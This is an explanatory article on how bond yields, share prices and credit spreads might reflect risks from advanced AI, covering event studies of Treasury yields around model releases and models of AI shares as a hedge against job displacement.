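# How financial markets price risks from advanced AI, and the risk of abrupt repricing

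## What it means for a market to price a risk

In financial markets, people trade claims on future money. A bond promises fixed payments, a share entitles its owner to part of a company's profits, and an insurance policy pays out if a stated loss occurs. The price of a claim depends on what investors think will happen before the money is due, so a danger they take seriously ought to move prices long before it arrives. Advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, make existing businesses worthless, expose its makers to huge legal liabilities, or earn too little to repay the people who financed it.

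Economists look for signs of risks from advanced AI in the prices of bonds, shares, loans and insurance, because prices reflect the expectations of people who lose money when they are wrong. If a price leaves out a risk, it can change abruptly when investors revise their beliefs. A large, fast change of this kind is called a repricing, and it hurts anyone who lent against the asset at its old price.

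A market prices a risk when the risk changes what buyers pay for an asset or the return they demand for holding it. A widely reported danger can still leave the price unchanged, because buyers think it very unlikely or because the asset will have paid out before the danger arrives.

### One formula for every asset

Suppose an asset pays out once, a year from now. A buyer starts from the expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. She takes something off for having to wait. Then comes a correction for risk, which depends on when the money arrives: a payment in a slump, when everybody is short, is worth more than the same sum in a boom. Finance theory packs all of this into one line:

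price = E[M × payoff]

E is the probability-weighted average over possible futures. M is the stochastic discount factor, the value today of one unit of consumption in a given future state of the world. It is the same for every asset. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, bases the formula on the absence of arbitrage, meaning that traders have no remaining chance of a riskless profit.

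Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely, and M is 0.90 in the boom and 1.06 in the slump. An asset that pays 100 either way costs 98, a safe return of about 2%. An asset that pays 100 only in the boom costs 45, and one that pays 100 only in the slump costs 53, although both pay 50 on average. Buyers of the boom asset earn about 11% on average, 9 points more than the safe return. Those 9 points are the risk premium, the extra expected return investors demand for bearing a risk they cannot diversify away. Buyers of the slump asset accept an average loss of about 6% because it insures them against the slump.

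The same formula applies to each kind of contract that matters for AI. A safe bond has a fixed payoff, so its price moves only with the average of M, and its yield rises when that average falls. A share price adds up M times the dividend over all future years, so it may move because of news about profits or about M, as Andrews and Farboodi (2025) point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*. A credit spread, the extra yield a borrower pays above a safe government bond of the same maturity, covers the chance of default times the share of the loan that lenders would lose, plus a premium because defaults cluster in bad times. An insurance premium is the discounted value of expected claims plus the insurer's costs, and insurers charge more where one event could hit many policyholders at once.

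Analysts can also work backwards from a spread to a probability of default. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, approximate this probability as 1 − exp(−S × T / (1 − R)), where S is the yearly spread, T the number of years and R the share of the debt that lenders recover. A spread of one percentage point over ten years, with a recovery of 60%, gives a 22% chance of default. That figure includes the risk premium, so the true chance is usually lower.

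### Five risks that share a name

"AI risk" in a conversation about markets may mean any of five things.

- Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or an equally irreversible disaster.
- Displacement risk is the risk that AI destroys the income of particular workers, companies or investors, even if the economy as a whole does well.
- Liability for harm is the risk that courts make a developer or user of AI pay for damage it has caused. It falls on those companies and on their insurers.
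- New regulation can restrict what AI companies sell or raise their costs, and it can do so before any harm has occurred.
- Disappointment risk is the risk that AI earns less than its investors and lenders paid for.

The risks of disappointment and displacement can move in opposite directions. A new model that is far more capable than expected makes disappointment less likely and displacement more likely, so the same news can be good for a lender to a data centre and bad for a lender to a software company.

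A fall in the shares of AI companies is usually evidence about regulation or disappointment, since both cut the profits of those companies in particular. Displacement tends to help AI companies, because they receive some of the income that others lose. Liability can ruin a single developer, though such a drop would normally follow a particular lawsuit. Extinction would make every asset worthless, so if fear of it drove the fall, long-dated government bonds should drop as well. Andrews and Farboodi give an exact version of this check. If two assets pay out on the same date, the probability that M is zero cancels when one price is divided by the other, so fear of extinction cannot change the ratio. The dates have to match because a rising chance of extinction lowers the value of later payouts more. Much of an AI company's profit lies further off than a railway's, so its shares would fall somewhat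 more.

Rising AI share prices are also poor evidence that AI is safe. Chow and colleagues observe that AI companies can earn high profits only in futures where AI does not kill everyone, so their share prices mostly reflect those futures. Even in those futures, a government might seize the profits, or the most successful company might not be publicly traded. Rapid growth would also raise the interest rate at which investors discount future profits, which could lower share prices by more than the higher profits raise them.

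### A bond that nobody may be left to collect

A government bond pays 100 in 30 years and nothing before. If investors want 2% a year, they pay 100 / 1.02³⁰, or about 55. If there is also a 1% chance each year that humanity dies out, the chance that somebody is there to collect is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, and the price falls to about 41. A buyer who pays that price and receives the 100 earns 1.02 / 0.99 − 1, or about 3.03% a year. The extinction risk adds 103 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) to the yield, but the expected return, counting the futures in which nobody is paid, is still 2% a year.

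In the formula, M is zero in every future without people, because a payment that nobody can spend has no value. Andrews and Farboodi note that M could also be zero in a world of unlimited plenty, where one more unit of consumption is worth nothing to anyone. An observer who sees the bond drop from 55 to 41 cannot tell from the price alone whether investors have extinction or unlimited plenty in mind.

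The calculation assumes that investors act on the 1%, but there is a serious argument that they would not. Normally, a trader who foresees a loss that others overlook can short the asset, which means selling a borrowed one and buying it back after the price falls. Trades made for this profit correct the price. After extinction no asset pays its owner, so nobody can profit from having predicted it. The economist Alex Tabarrok wrote that "You can't short the apocalypse" and concluded that steady markets are little comfort, because traders might as well ignore the information if no trade helps. Econlib (2017) argued that if everything is destroyed, there is no obvious reason for one asset's price to change relative to another's.

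The dispute returned in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Peter Berezin, chief strategist at the investment research firm BCA Research, put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war within a year at 10% but still advised investors to stay bullish on stocks. Buiter (2022), an economist at Columbia University, replied in a column. He agreed that nobody can hedge an apocalypse, but argued that the risk of a future without profits still lowers the fair value of shares and government debt today.

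Buiter has the stronger argument about value. The Econlib argument holds when comparing two assets that pay out on the same date, but not when comparing a 30-year bond with cash that can be spent now.

Someone who accepts the 1% and finds the bond still at 55 should want to borrow on those terms, spending the 55 now and owing 100 in thirty years, with a 26% chance of never having to repay. In the essay that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give a more extreme example, in which a person who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year, and otherwise expects the same income as now, gains by borrowing at any interest rate below 100%. They add that a trader who bets on rising yields makes money if other investors adopt the same view before extinction occurs. Both strategies are harder to use than ordinary short selling, because few people can borrow for decades at a government's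 rate, and a bet on rising yields can lose money for years first. Extinction risk can therefore affect prices, but traders have less reason to price it in than they have for another risk of the same size.

The closest historical test is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The S&P 500 index of American shares fell about 7% and regained most of that when the Soviet Union backed down, according to Buiter (2022), in *Markets are in denial about nuclear risk*. A fall of that size is consistent with investors either thinking war unlikely or ignoring the worst case for Tabarrok's reason. A study by Finer, summarised by Chow and colleagues, is more informative. It found that shares fell further in companies whose headquarters were more exposed to the Cuban missiles, as we would expect if investors were pricing a limited strike that some companies and shareholders would survive.

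### Disasters that people survive

A disaster that people survive can lower the yield on a bond that still pays, whereas extinction raises it. Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, counted 60 collapses of 15% or more in income per head among 35 countries over a hundred years, a chance of 1.7% a year for each country. People who live through such a collapse are poor, so M is high and an asset that still pays is especially valuable. With the risk aversion in Barro's main calibration, a collapse of 29%, the average in his data, makes a unit of consumption almost four times as valuable as in normal times. If a 1% yearly chance of that collapse replaces extinction in the bond example, the yield falls from 2% to about −0.9%, instead of rising to 3.03%.

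In Barro's full model, adding disasters cuts the expected return on short-term government bills from 12.7% to 3.5%. Some of the historical returns he reports fit the model. During the Great Depression, shares lost an average of 15.3% a year after inflation while bills gained 7.5%. In the world wars, however, bills also lost heavily, by 9% a year in the first and 18% in the second, usually because inflation eroded the real value of government debt. A safe asset gains in a disaster only if the borrower survives and repays in money that still has purchasing power. Barro therefore treats nuclear war separately, because it would raise the chances of both disaster and default, and its effect on the bill rate is unclear.

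Displacement of workers may resemble a survivable disaster more than extinction. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero and the premium on shares widens from 6% to over 20%. If the model is roughly right, investors could expect a great deal from AI even while bond yields are low.

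### Event studies and market efficiency

A price reflects every influence at once, so researchers isolate the effect of one kind of news with an event study, which tests whether prices move unusually around the dates when that news arrives. Eugene Fama and three colleagues introduced the method in a 1969 study of stock splits. They used earlier data to estimate how each share moved with the market, subtracted that from its actual return, and averaged the remainder, called the abnormal return, across many events. In an example from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the shares of 88 American companies rose about 5% around the announcement of their first dividends and showed no significant abnormal returns before or after.

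Andrews and Farboodi apply the idea to 30 release dates of major AI models, around which long-term US government bond yields fell. Because many other things move bond yields, they also drew random dates 5,000 times from the same calendar years to see how often a move as large would occur by chance. Their main window opens 30 trading days before each release because some outsiders had tried the models early. This kind of design can show that investors reacted to the news, but the conclusions they drew from that reaction also require a theory of M.

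Event studies rely on market efficiency, the hypothesis that prices already reflect the available information. In the version researchers test most, that means public information, and nobody can expect to beat the market systematically by using it. An efficient price can still be wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish write in their essay that the current price almost certainly is, but that nobody knows in which direction. They also recall some striking successes. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, investors seem to have identified the responsible supplier before any definitive public information. When the United States announced hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose 461%, though the public did not know that the bombs used lithium. In both cases, however, a trader who guessed right could collect the profit.

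The record is weaker over long horizons, which matter for most AI risks. Robert Shiller found in 1981 that share prices swing far more than later dividends can justify, if investors' discount rate is constant. The ratio of dividends to prices explains only 15% of the variation in excess returns over one year but 60% over five. Investors may make mistakes that last for years, or the return they demand may vary. It is hard to tell which from the data, because every test of efficiency also tests an assumed model of M. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem. It also applies to transformative AI, meaning AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards or on human survival. Low long-term yields could mean that investors do not expect such technology, that they are mistaken, or that the model linking it to yields is wrong.

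## Government bond yields and the arrival of transformative AI

The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. In the United States, investors can read it directly from the yields on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. Chow and colleagues argue that long-term real rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI, whether they think it will enrich everyone or kill everyone. People who expect to be ten times richer or dead by 2050 have little or no reason to save for it. They would therefore save less and borrow more, and real rates would have to rise until enough people were willing to lend.

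### The interest-rate formula

The argument fits into one line:

r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ(γ+1)σ²

- r is the yearly real interest rate on a safe loan.
- ρ (rho) is impatience, the rate at which people discount next year's well-being merely because it comes later.
- δ (delta) is the yearly chance of extinction.
- g is the expected yearly growth of consumption per head.
- γ (gamma) is risk aversion, which also measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If consumption doubles, one more unit is worth half as much when γ is 1 and a quarter as much when γ is 2.
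- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of growth, a measure of how uncertain people are about it.

The last term has a minus sign because people save more as a precaution when growth is uncertain, which lowers the rate. The formula follows from the pricing rule price = E[M × payoff] if growth is lognormal. Chow and colleagues include δ in ρ and take g as the average of log growth, so their last term is ½γ²σ², but the two formulas are equivalent.

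With ρ at 1%, the formula gives these real rates:

| What people expect | r if γ = 1 | r if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth (g = 1%, σ = 2%) | 1.96% | 2.88% |
| Ordinary growth and a 1% yearly chance of extinction | 2.96% | 3.88% |
| Explosive growth (g = 30%, σ = 2%) | 30.96% | 60.88% |
| Faster but very uncertain growth (g = 3%, σ = 15%) | 1.75% | 0.25% |

Chow and colleagues use growth of 30% a year as the threshold for transformative AI that goes well. In their example, which leaves out uncertainty and sets γ to 1, the real rate rises from 2% to 31%. The prediction that rates will rise can fail, as the bottom row shows. Expected growth there is three times the ordinary rate, but the real rate falls because people are so unsure of the growth that they save against bad outcomes.

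Investors are not certain of 30% growth, and a small chance of it raises long-term bond yields surprisingly little. Suppose a 30-year bond pays 100 at maturity, the ordinary real rate is 2%, and there is a 10% chance that explosive growth starts in year 20 and raises the rate to 31% from then on. The bond is worth about 55 without explosive growth and about 3 with it. The weighted average is just under 50, which corresponds to a yield of 2.3%. The 10% chance adds only about a third of a percentage point because the bond can lose no more than its whole value if AI takes off. A 50% chance would raise the yield to 4.1%. Low yields are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth within the life of the bond, but they are poor evidence that investors rule it out.

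### Long timelines or a market mistake

*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), whose title refers to artificial general intelligence and the efficient market hypothesis, considers why real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. It argues that either markets were right that transformative AI was unlikely within that time, or they were badly underestimating how soon it would come. If markets were wrong, philanthropists could borrow cheaply to do good immediately, and anyone could try to profit by betting that real rates would rise.

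Others soon used the low rates as evidence against early AI. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cited a one-year real rate of 1.2% on 10 May 2023 and called it "utterly at odds" with the development of AGI in the next 20 years. The 30-year real rate that day was 1.6%. These rates are hard to reconcile with a confident forecast of an early take-off, but by the arithmetic above they don't rule out a one-in-ten chance of it. The one-year rate is even weaker evidence because it mostly reflects expectations for the coming year.

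The dilemma also depends on growth expectations moving real rates in practice. Many older studies found a weak or even negative relationship. Chow and colleagues attribute this to how those studies measured expected inflation, usually by extrapolating past inflation. In September 2023 that method would have put expected American inflation for the coming year at 3.7%, when professional forecasters expected 2.7%. Using inflation-linked bonds, and surveys of ten-year inflation forecasts from 89 countries, they find that higher expected growth goes with higher real rates. The June 2026 version of their paper, now called *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, still reports the relationship, according to Andrews and Farboodi. This is decent evidence for ordinary changes in growth, but no country in the data has grown at anything near 30% a year, so applying the relationship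 to explosive growth relies on theory.

The theory has known exceptions. If people care only about how much they consume relative to others, growth that lifts everyone equally doesn't make anyone feel richer, so they have no reason to save less. New goods can have a similar effect. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that if growth consists largely of products that don't exist yet, such as a cure for ageing, money could be worth as much to a rich person in 2050 as to a poorer one now. Chow and colleagues accept both exceptions for growth, but the prospect of extinction should still raise real rates in all the models they examine.

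### Bond yields around thirty model releases

Andrews and Farboodi's event study covers 31 flagship models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The models have 30 release dates because GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1 came out on the same day.

On average, Treasury yields fell around these AI model releases by more than ten basis points at some maturities, and they were still lower 30 trading days (about six weeks) later. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Early access to the models might explain some of this timing, since METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public. But it is doubtful that what a few testers knew moved the Treasury market.

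Andrews and Farboodi report results for two windows, from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, and from 30 before to 30 after. Because the windows of different releases overlap, they estimate the effects of all releases together in a regression on daily yield changes. They then test how often chance alone would produce a change as large. The permutation test, which uses 5,000 sets of random dates, assumes that release dates within a year are as good as random. That is doubtful if one company hurries out a model because a rival has just released one. The time-shift test keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the whole series of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows for rivalry between companies but assumes that yields behave in the same way throughout. The test also needs many months of later data, so it leaves out releases after 7 July 2025.

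For ten-year Treasuries, the permutation test gives a p-value below 0.005 in the short window and 0.04 in the long one. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect.) The time-shift test gives 0.04 and 0.19. For ten-year TIPS the four values are 0.01, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.21. But Andrews and Farboodi tested twelve bonds, and with twelve tries one of them may well look significant by luck. To correct for this, they compare the largest moves among the twelve with the largest moves in each placebo sample. The corrected p-values are:

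| Releases | Permutation, ±15 days | Permutation, ±30 days | Time-shift, ±15 days | Time-shift, ±30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 dates | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 "faster" dates | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 "slower" dates | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Andrews and Farboodi classify releases as "faster" or "slower" progress than expected using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. They use a question about when a single AI system will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, control robots and do well on several tests of knowledge. A release counts as faster if the median forecast moved closer to the present in the 15 trading days on either side of it. Yields fell around those releases and did not change significantly around the others. In the short window, yields fell most where the forecast moved closer by the most, with a corrected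 p-value of 0.003. In the long window, that relationship was not significant (0.441).

A reader with no prior preference between the windows should double the smaller p-value, which gives 0.078 for the permutation test on all dates and 0.014 for the test on the faster releases. The evidence is therefore fairly strong for the faster releases and suggestive for the whole sample.

Several checks support the result. GPT-4 appeared four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, which could have distorted the average, but the results are similar after dropping any single date. Their direction also holds after dropping two or three dates, and after controlling for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news. According to the 2025 abstract by Andrews and Farboodi, the first published results covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, and the more frequent releases of 2025 show the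 same pattern. Overlap between the release windows is harder to correct. Sixteen of the dates fall in 2025, and their 31-day windows add up to about twice the roughly 250 trading days in a year, which leaves very few days outside any window for comparison.

### The extinction channel and the size of the effect

Less fear of extinction among investors (or less hope of unlimited plenty, which has the same effect on bonds) can't fully explain the lower yields around releases. If that were the only change, the ratio of an ordinary Treasury's price to that of a TIPS with the same maturity would not change. But the ratio rises around releases, and the rise is at least marginally significant for maturities of nine years or more. Less fear of extinction may still be part of the explanation, because the ratio would also rise if that fear and expected inflation fell together.

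Andrews and Farboodi estimate how much beliefs would have had to change by applying a version of the interest-rate formula to the years beyond the next ten. The average release lowers the real rate for those years by 0.098 percentage points. If the cause is growth, the fall in g is 0.098 divided by γ, so with γ at 2, expected growth has fallen by 0.049 points a year. If the cause is the chance of an extreme outcome, δ has fallen by the full 0.098 points, because it has no multiplier in the formula. Growing uncertainty seems to play little part. Uncertainty about a lasting growth rate compounds, so it should lower the most distant rates the most, but the data don't show this pattern.

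These small numbers add up to implausible totals over 30 releases. Expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, from 2% a year to about half a percent, during three years of rapid progress in AI. Alternatively, investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points. Their initial estimate must then have been at least 2.93%, unless it rose again between releases. A 2.93% yearly chance amounts to about 45% over twenty years, and few bond investors can have believed that in 2022. Andrews and Farboodi call the magnitudes surprisingly large and some of the assumptions behind them implausible.

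### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Andrews and Farboodi's "Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?" reports falling yields in both its 2025 and 2026 versions. When the 2025 version appeared, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution answered the title's question with "No", but the 2026 version concludes that investors do take the possibility seriously. The post's answer assumed that lower yields mean lower growth expectations or less belief in extreme outcomes. Several economists have since proposed reasons why they might not.

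One reason concerns who gains from AI. In a model by Caleb Maresca, presented on Marginal Revolution, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. The households that set the price of safe bonds own few such assets, and their wages may lose value. They expect to consume less even as the economy grows faster, so they want safe savings, and yields fall slightly at every maturity. His paper from a year earlier, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), found nearly the opposite. It assumes that a household's wealth when transformative AI is invented determines how much AI labour it will control. Households therefore compete to build up wealth beforehand, which pushes one-year interest rates up to 10–16%. Whether yields rise or fall thus depends on how AI income is distributed, which is unknown.

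A savings glut could also lower yields. In the January 2026 version of *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, the economist Ricardo Caballero models an economy in which the gains from AI go mostly to owners of capital, who save a larger share as they get richer. Their extra saving raises demand for assets, including safe ones. Unlike Maresca's mechanism, this one is compatible with rising consumption for most people. But in the paper's latest abstract, real rates rise while optimism finances the building of AI capacity, and end lower only once the capacity is in place. A 30-year yield averages over both phases, so the model no longer gives a clear prediction for the weeks around a release.

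Both mechanisms work through gains to shareholders, which should raise share prices. Andrews and Farboodi find no clear movement around AI model releases in the S&P 500 or the shares of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. This is some evidence against both mechanisms, though the volatility of shares could hide an effect, and some of the gains would go to the owners of private companies such as OpenAI.

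The third possible explanation is that public finances become safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, start from the fact that future budget surpluses back government debt. When productivity grows faster, tax revenue rises roughly in step with the economy while most spending doesn't, so bondholders are more likely to be repaid in full. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth a year would raise the value of American debt by $1.3 trillion, about 4%, and lower Treasury yields by about 70 basis points if markets fully priced it in. In their data, ten-year yields fell by 9 basis points over fifteen days around 17 releases. A rise in expected growth of little more than 0.01 points per release would explain that, which is far more plausible than the numbers in the previous section.

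The calculation has weaknesses. In Kung and colleagues' baseline, expected surpluses over the next 30 years are worth minus $12.5 trillion, so the entire value of the debt comes from surpluses after 2055. Congress might also give any windfall away, as it did with tax cuts in 2001 and 2003. And if an American default had become less likely, insurance against it should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi see no consistent change in the price of five-year default insurance. Kung and colleagues could reply that the United States would sooner inflate its debt away than default, and expected inflation did fall in their data. But yields also fell on TIPS, which protect their owners from inflation. Even so, bond investors take the idea seriously. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* cites better fiscal prospects and precautionary saving as reasons why AI may lower real rates in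 the medium term, even if it speeds up growth later.

None of these explanations accounts for yields falling after good news but not moving after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the "slower" releases were not really bad news. On another Metaculus question, whether AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the faster releases and 0.5 points around the slower ones. Most of that movement came in 2022 and 2023, before the forecast settled above 95%, so the question provides little evidence about later releases.

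### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in that sample are closed, meaning the company does not release the trained parameters (the weights). *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added models whose weights anyone can download, from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and others, bringing the total to 24 closed and 23 open releases. Fifteen trading days after a closed release, 30-year Treasury yields were 13 to 18 basis points lower than 15 days before it, relative to trend. After an open release, they were 11 to 15 basis points higher. These changes roughly cancel, so the average over all 47 releases is close to zero.

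This removes much of the puzzle about size, since yields no longer have to fall release after release. But it is unclear why open and closed models should differ, because they use much the same technology and the interest-rate formula has no term for licensing. Björkegren checked whether the contrast reflects the models' quality, how far they trail the best ones, or whether their makers are Chinese, but none of these explains it consistently. Neither does the direction in which the Metaculus forecast moved, which is central to Andrews and Farboodi's analysis. When Andrews and Farboodi add Meta and DeepSeek to their list, yields still fall around the faster releases, but the fall is less statistically significant.

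One possible explanation is that an open model gives thousands of companies a reason to borrow and invest in building their own systems, which would push yields up, while a closed model mostly benefits its maker. Björkegren mentions this possibility without testing it, and also warns that the timing of releases may be related to market movements for some unconnected reason. The estimates for open releases are less certain, with p-values between 0.04 and 0.08, and in some checks they are hard to distinguish from the trend. Until there are more releases to study, the contrast between open and closed releases is a good reason not to treat the yield change around a release as a measure of what investors think about AI in general.

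### Whether investors would act on their beliefs

All of this assumes that people trade on their views about AI. A bet on unlimited plenty is not much better than a bet on extinction, since it pays out when everyone is already rich. In both cases, investors have to profit earlier, when other investors change their minds.

Limits on borrowing are a weaker objection than they first appear, because pension funds, insurers and foreign central banks own trillions of dollars of long-term bonds and can act on a belief about AI by selling them. Chow and colleagues also examine a standard model in which households can't borrow against risky incomes. The real rate is lower in this model, but it responds to expected growth exactly as it does in the basic formula. The response can differ if income risk rises or falls with the economy.

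The bet on higher real yields described in 2023 has paid off so far. The 30-year real yield rose from 1.6% in May 2023 to 3.31% on 3 December 2026. A rise of that size cuts the price of an inflation-linked bond with a single payment 30 years away by about 40%, and someone who had sold such a bond short would have gained accordingly. However, yields may have risen for reasons unrelated to AI, so the gain does not show that the reasoning behind the bet was right.

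Most bond investors may not think about AI. The evidence from release dates suggests that some do react to AI news, but yields could still be far from the right level. Even people who do think about AI have underestimated how fast it would improve. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a forecasting contest on MATH, a test of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected the best AI model to score about 13% by the middle of 2022 and about 50% in 2025. Google's Minerva model scored about 50% in June 2022.

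If forecasters who had studied the question were that far off, investors who rarely think about AI may well also be too slow. This makes a market mistake more plausible, but a single test is weak evidence. The test also measures capabilities, whereas bond yields depend on consumption over decades, so an investor could have predicted the mathematics scores correctly and still had no reason to sell a 30-year bond. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) find in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts' economic forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive.

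### The high yields of late 2026

Long-term rates are no longer low. On 3 December 2026 the ten-year Treasury yielded 5.07% and the 30-year 5.42%, according to the Chinese market report *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (Yicai, 2026). In September the 30-year yield reached 5.48%, its highest since 2004 (Singh, *US 30-year Treasury yield hits highest since 2004 as global selloff deepens*). *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the increase in ten-year yields between late February and late September came from real yields. At an auction on 19 November, ten-year TIPS sold at a real yield of 2.903%, the highest at any such auction since July 2002 (*Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen*, 2026). Chow and colleagues said real rates would rise if investors began to expect transformative AI. The increase is consistent with investors having begun to do so, but does not prove that they have.

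There are several other explanations. The Business Times' *US bond sell-off drives 30-year yields to near-two decade high* listed government deficits of nearly $2 trillion a year, inflation stuck above the Federal Reserve's target, fewer traditional buyers of long-term bonds, and heavy corporate borrowing to pay for AI. War with Iran had also driven up energy prices. Some of the movement plainly reflects monetary policy. Between 9 and 13 November, the ten-year real yield rose from 2.66% to 2.91% while expected inflation hardly changed, which *US-Anleihen* (2026) attributes to expectations of a stricter Federal Reserve. New beliefs about the 2040s can't easily explain a rise of a quarter of a point in four trading days. On 4 December, the ten-year yield dropped 6.8 basis points after an unexpected fall in employment, according to RTTNews' *Treasuries Move Notably Higher Following Soft Jobs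 Data* (2026).

AI can also raise real rates without anyone expecting explosive growth or extinction, because building data centres requires heavy borrowing. Robertson (2026), in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, linked the highest real borrowing costs in more than a decade to bond sales by AI companies and governments. In October the firm Yardeni Research argued that strong investment demand and scarcer saving were pushing up the real rate that keeps the economy in balance, according to Asianet Newsable's *Yardeni Says AI Buildout Is Adding To Inflation Pressure*. Caballero's latest model produces the same pattern during a boom. The borrowers themselves must still expect a lot from AI. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on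 investment in 2025 and risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match.

In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, the economist Robin Brooks (2026) doubts that AI borrowing is the main cause of high long-term yields and blames government debt instead. AI shares fell sharply in early November on worries about tighter rules for data centres, but long-term yields barely moved. Brooks argues that yields should have dropped if AI borrowing had been holding them up. The test is reasonable but covers only one week. Good news about AI seems to lower yields around model releases, so bad news may raise them, which could have hidden the effect of less borrowing.

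Comparing maturities is a little more informative. In early December, the real yield was 2.81% on two-year TIPS, 2.93% on ten-year TIPS and 3.31% on 30-year TIPS. In May 2023, the one-year real rate was 1.2% and the 30-year rate was 1.6%. Short and long real rates have risen by similar amounts, roughly 1.6 and 1.7 percentage points. Expectations of an upheaval in the 2040s would have raised long rates much more than short ones. Expectations of an upheaval that could come in any year from now on would raise all rates together, but so would tight monetary policy in a booming economy, and both of these are visibly present.

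If AI did explain the whole 1.7-point rise in the 30-year real yield, and investors expected bonds to be worthless after extinction or unlimited plenty, they would be putting the chance of one of those outcomes within 30 years at about 40%. Expectations of slightly faster growth could also explain part of the rise. In the modest scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. If investors expected a lasting half-point increase, the formula would add half a point to real yields with γ at 1, and a full point with γ at 2. An effect of that size could easily be part of the rise, but deficits, energy prices and the Federal Reserve also contributed, and nobody has yet found a way to separate AI's effect from theirs.

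## AI shares as insurance, and tests of AI risk in stock returns

Households that expect to lose income to AI might buy safe bonds, which is one proposed reason why Treasury yields fall around model releases. They could also buy shares in the companies that would receive that income. If they then lost their jobs to AI, their shares would gain value. With enough such buyers, AI shares could be expensive even if the buyers expected to lose money on them in most years.

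*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this idea. Chen is an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, and AI agents wrote most of the paper from his page-and-a-half outline. The model builds on Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas (2012), who argued that growth stocks earn low returns because they protect their owners against losses from innovation.

### How displacement creates a premium

In the model, total consumption normally grows by 2% a year. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity that raises total consumption by half. The typical household's share halves at the same time, so its consumption falls by a quarter (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). The gains go to founders and early investors with private stakes in AI companies. Outsiders can't buy these stakes, and some of the companies that will gain may not exist yet.

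The household can buy listed AI shares, which pay 15% of all dividends before a singularity and 32% afterwards. Total dividends also grow by half, so AI dividends rise to 3.2 times their old level, while the dividends of all other companies rise by only 20%. With the risk aversion Chen assumes (γ = 4), losing a quarter of its consumption makes an extra unit of consumption worth 3.2 times as much to the household, so AI shares pay the most when it most needs the money.

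A simplified example shows the effect on prices. Suppose the chance of a singularity is 1%, each share pays out only once, a year from now, and the stochastic discount factor M is 0.95 in an ordinary year and 3.00 after a singularity.

| | Payoff in an ordinary year (99%) | Payoff after a singularity (1%) | Expected payoff | Price | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI share | 100 | 320 | 102.2 | 103.65 | −1.4% |
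| Other share | 100 | 120 | 100.2 | 97.65 | 2.6% |

The AI share costs 6.0 more. If M were 0.95 in both outcomes, the share's higher expected payoff would add only 1.9 to its price. The remaining 4.1 is the price of insurance, which makes buyers lose 1.4% on average.

The premium exists because households can't buy the private stakes. If they could, and shared fully in the gains, their consumption would rise by half after a singularity instead of falling. M would then drop to about 0.19, and the two shares would cost nearly the same, 94.7 and 94.3. Households can't all protect themselves by buying listed shares because the supply is limited, so their demand mostly pushes up the price.

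Real shares pay dividends for many years, so the premium builds up. Chen calculates these ratios of price to yearly dividends:

| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares | Other shares | AI shares relative to others | The same, if a fifth of singularities cause extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

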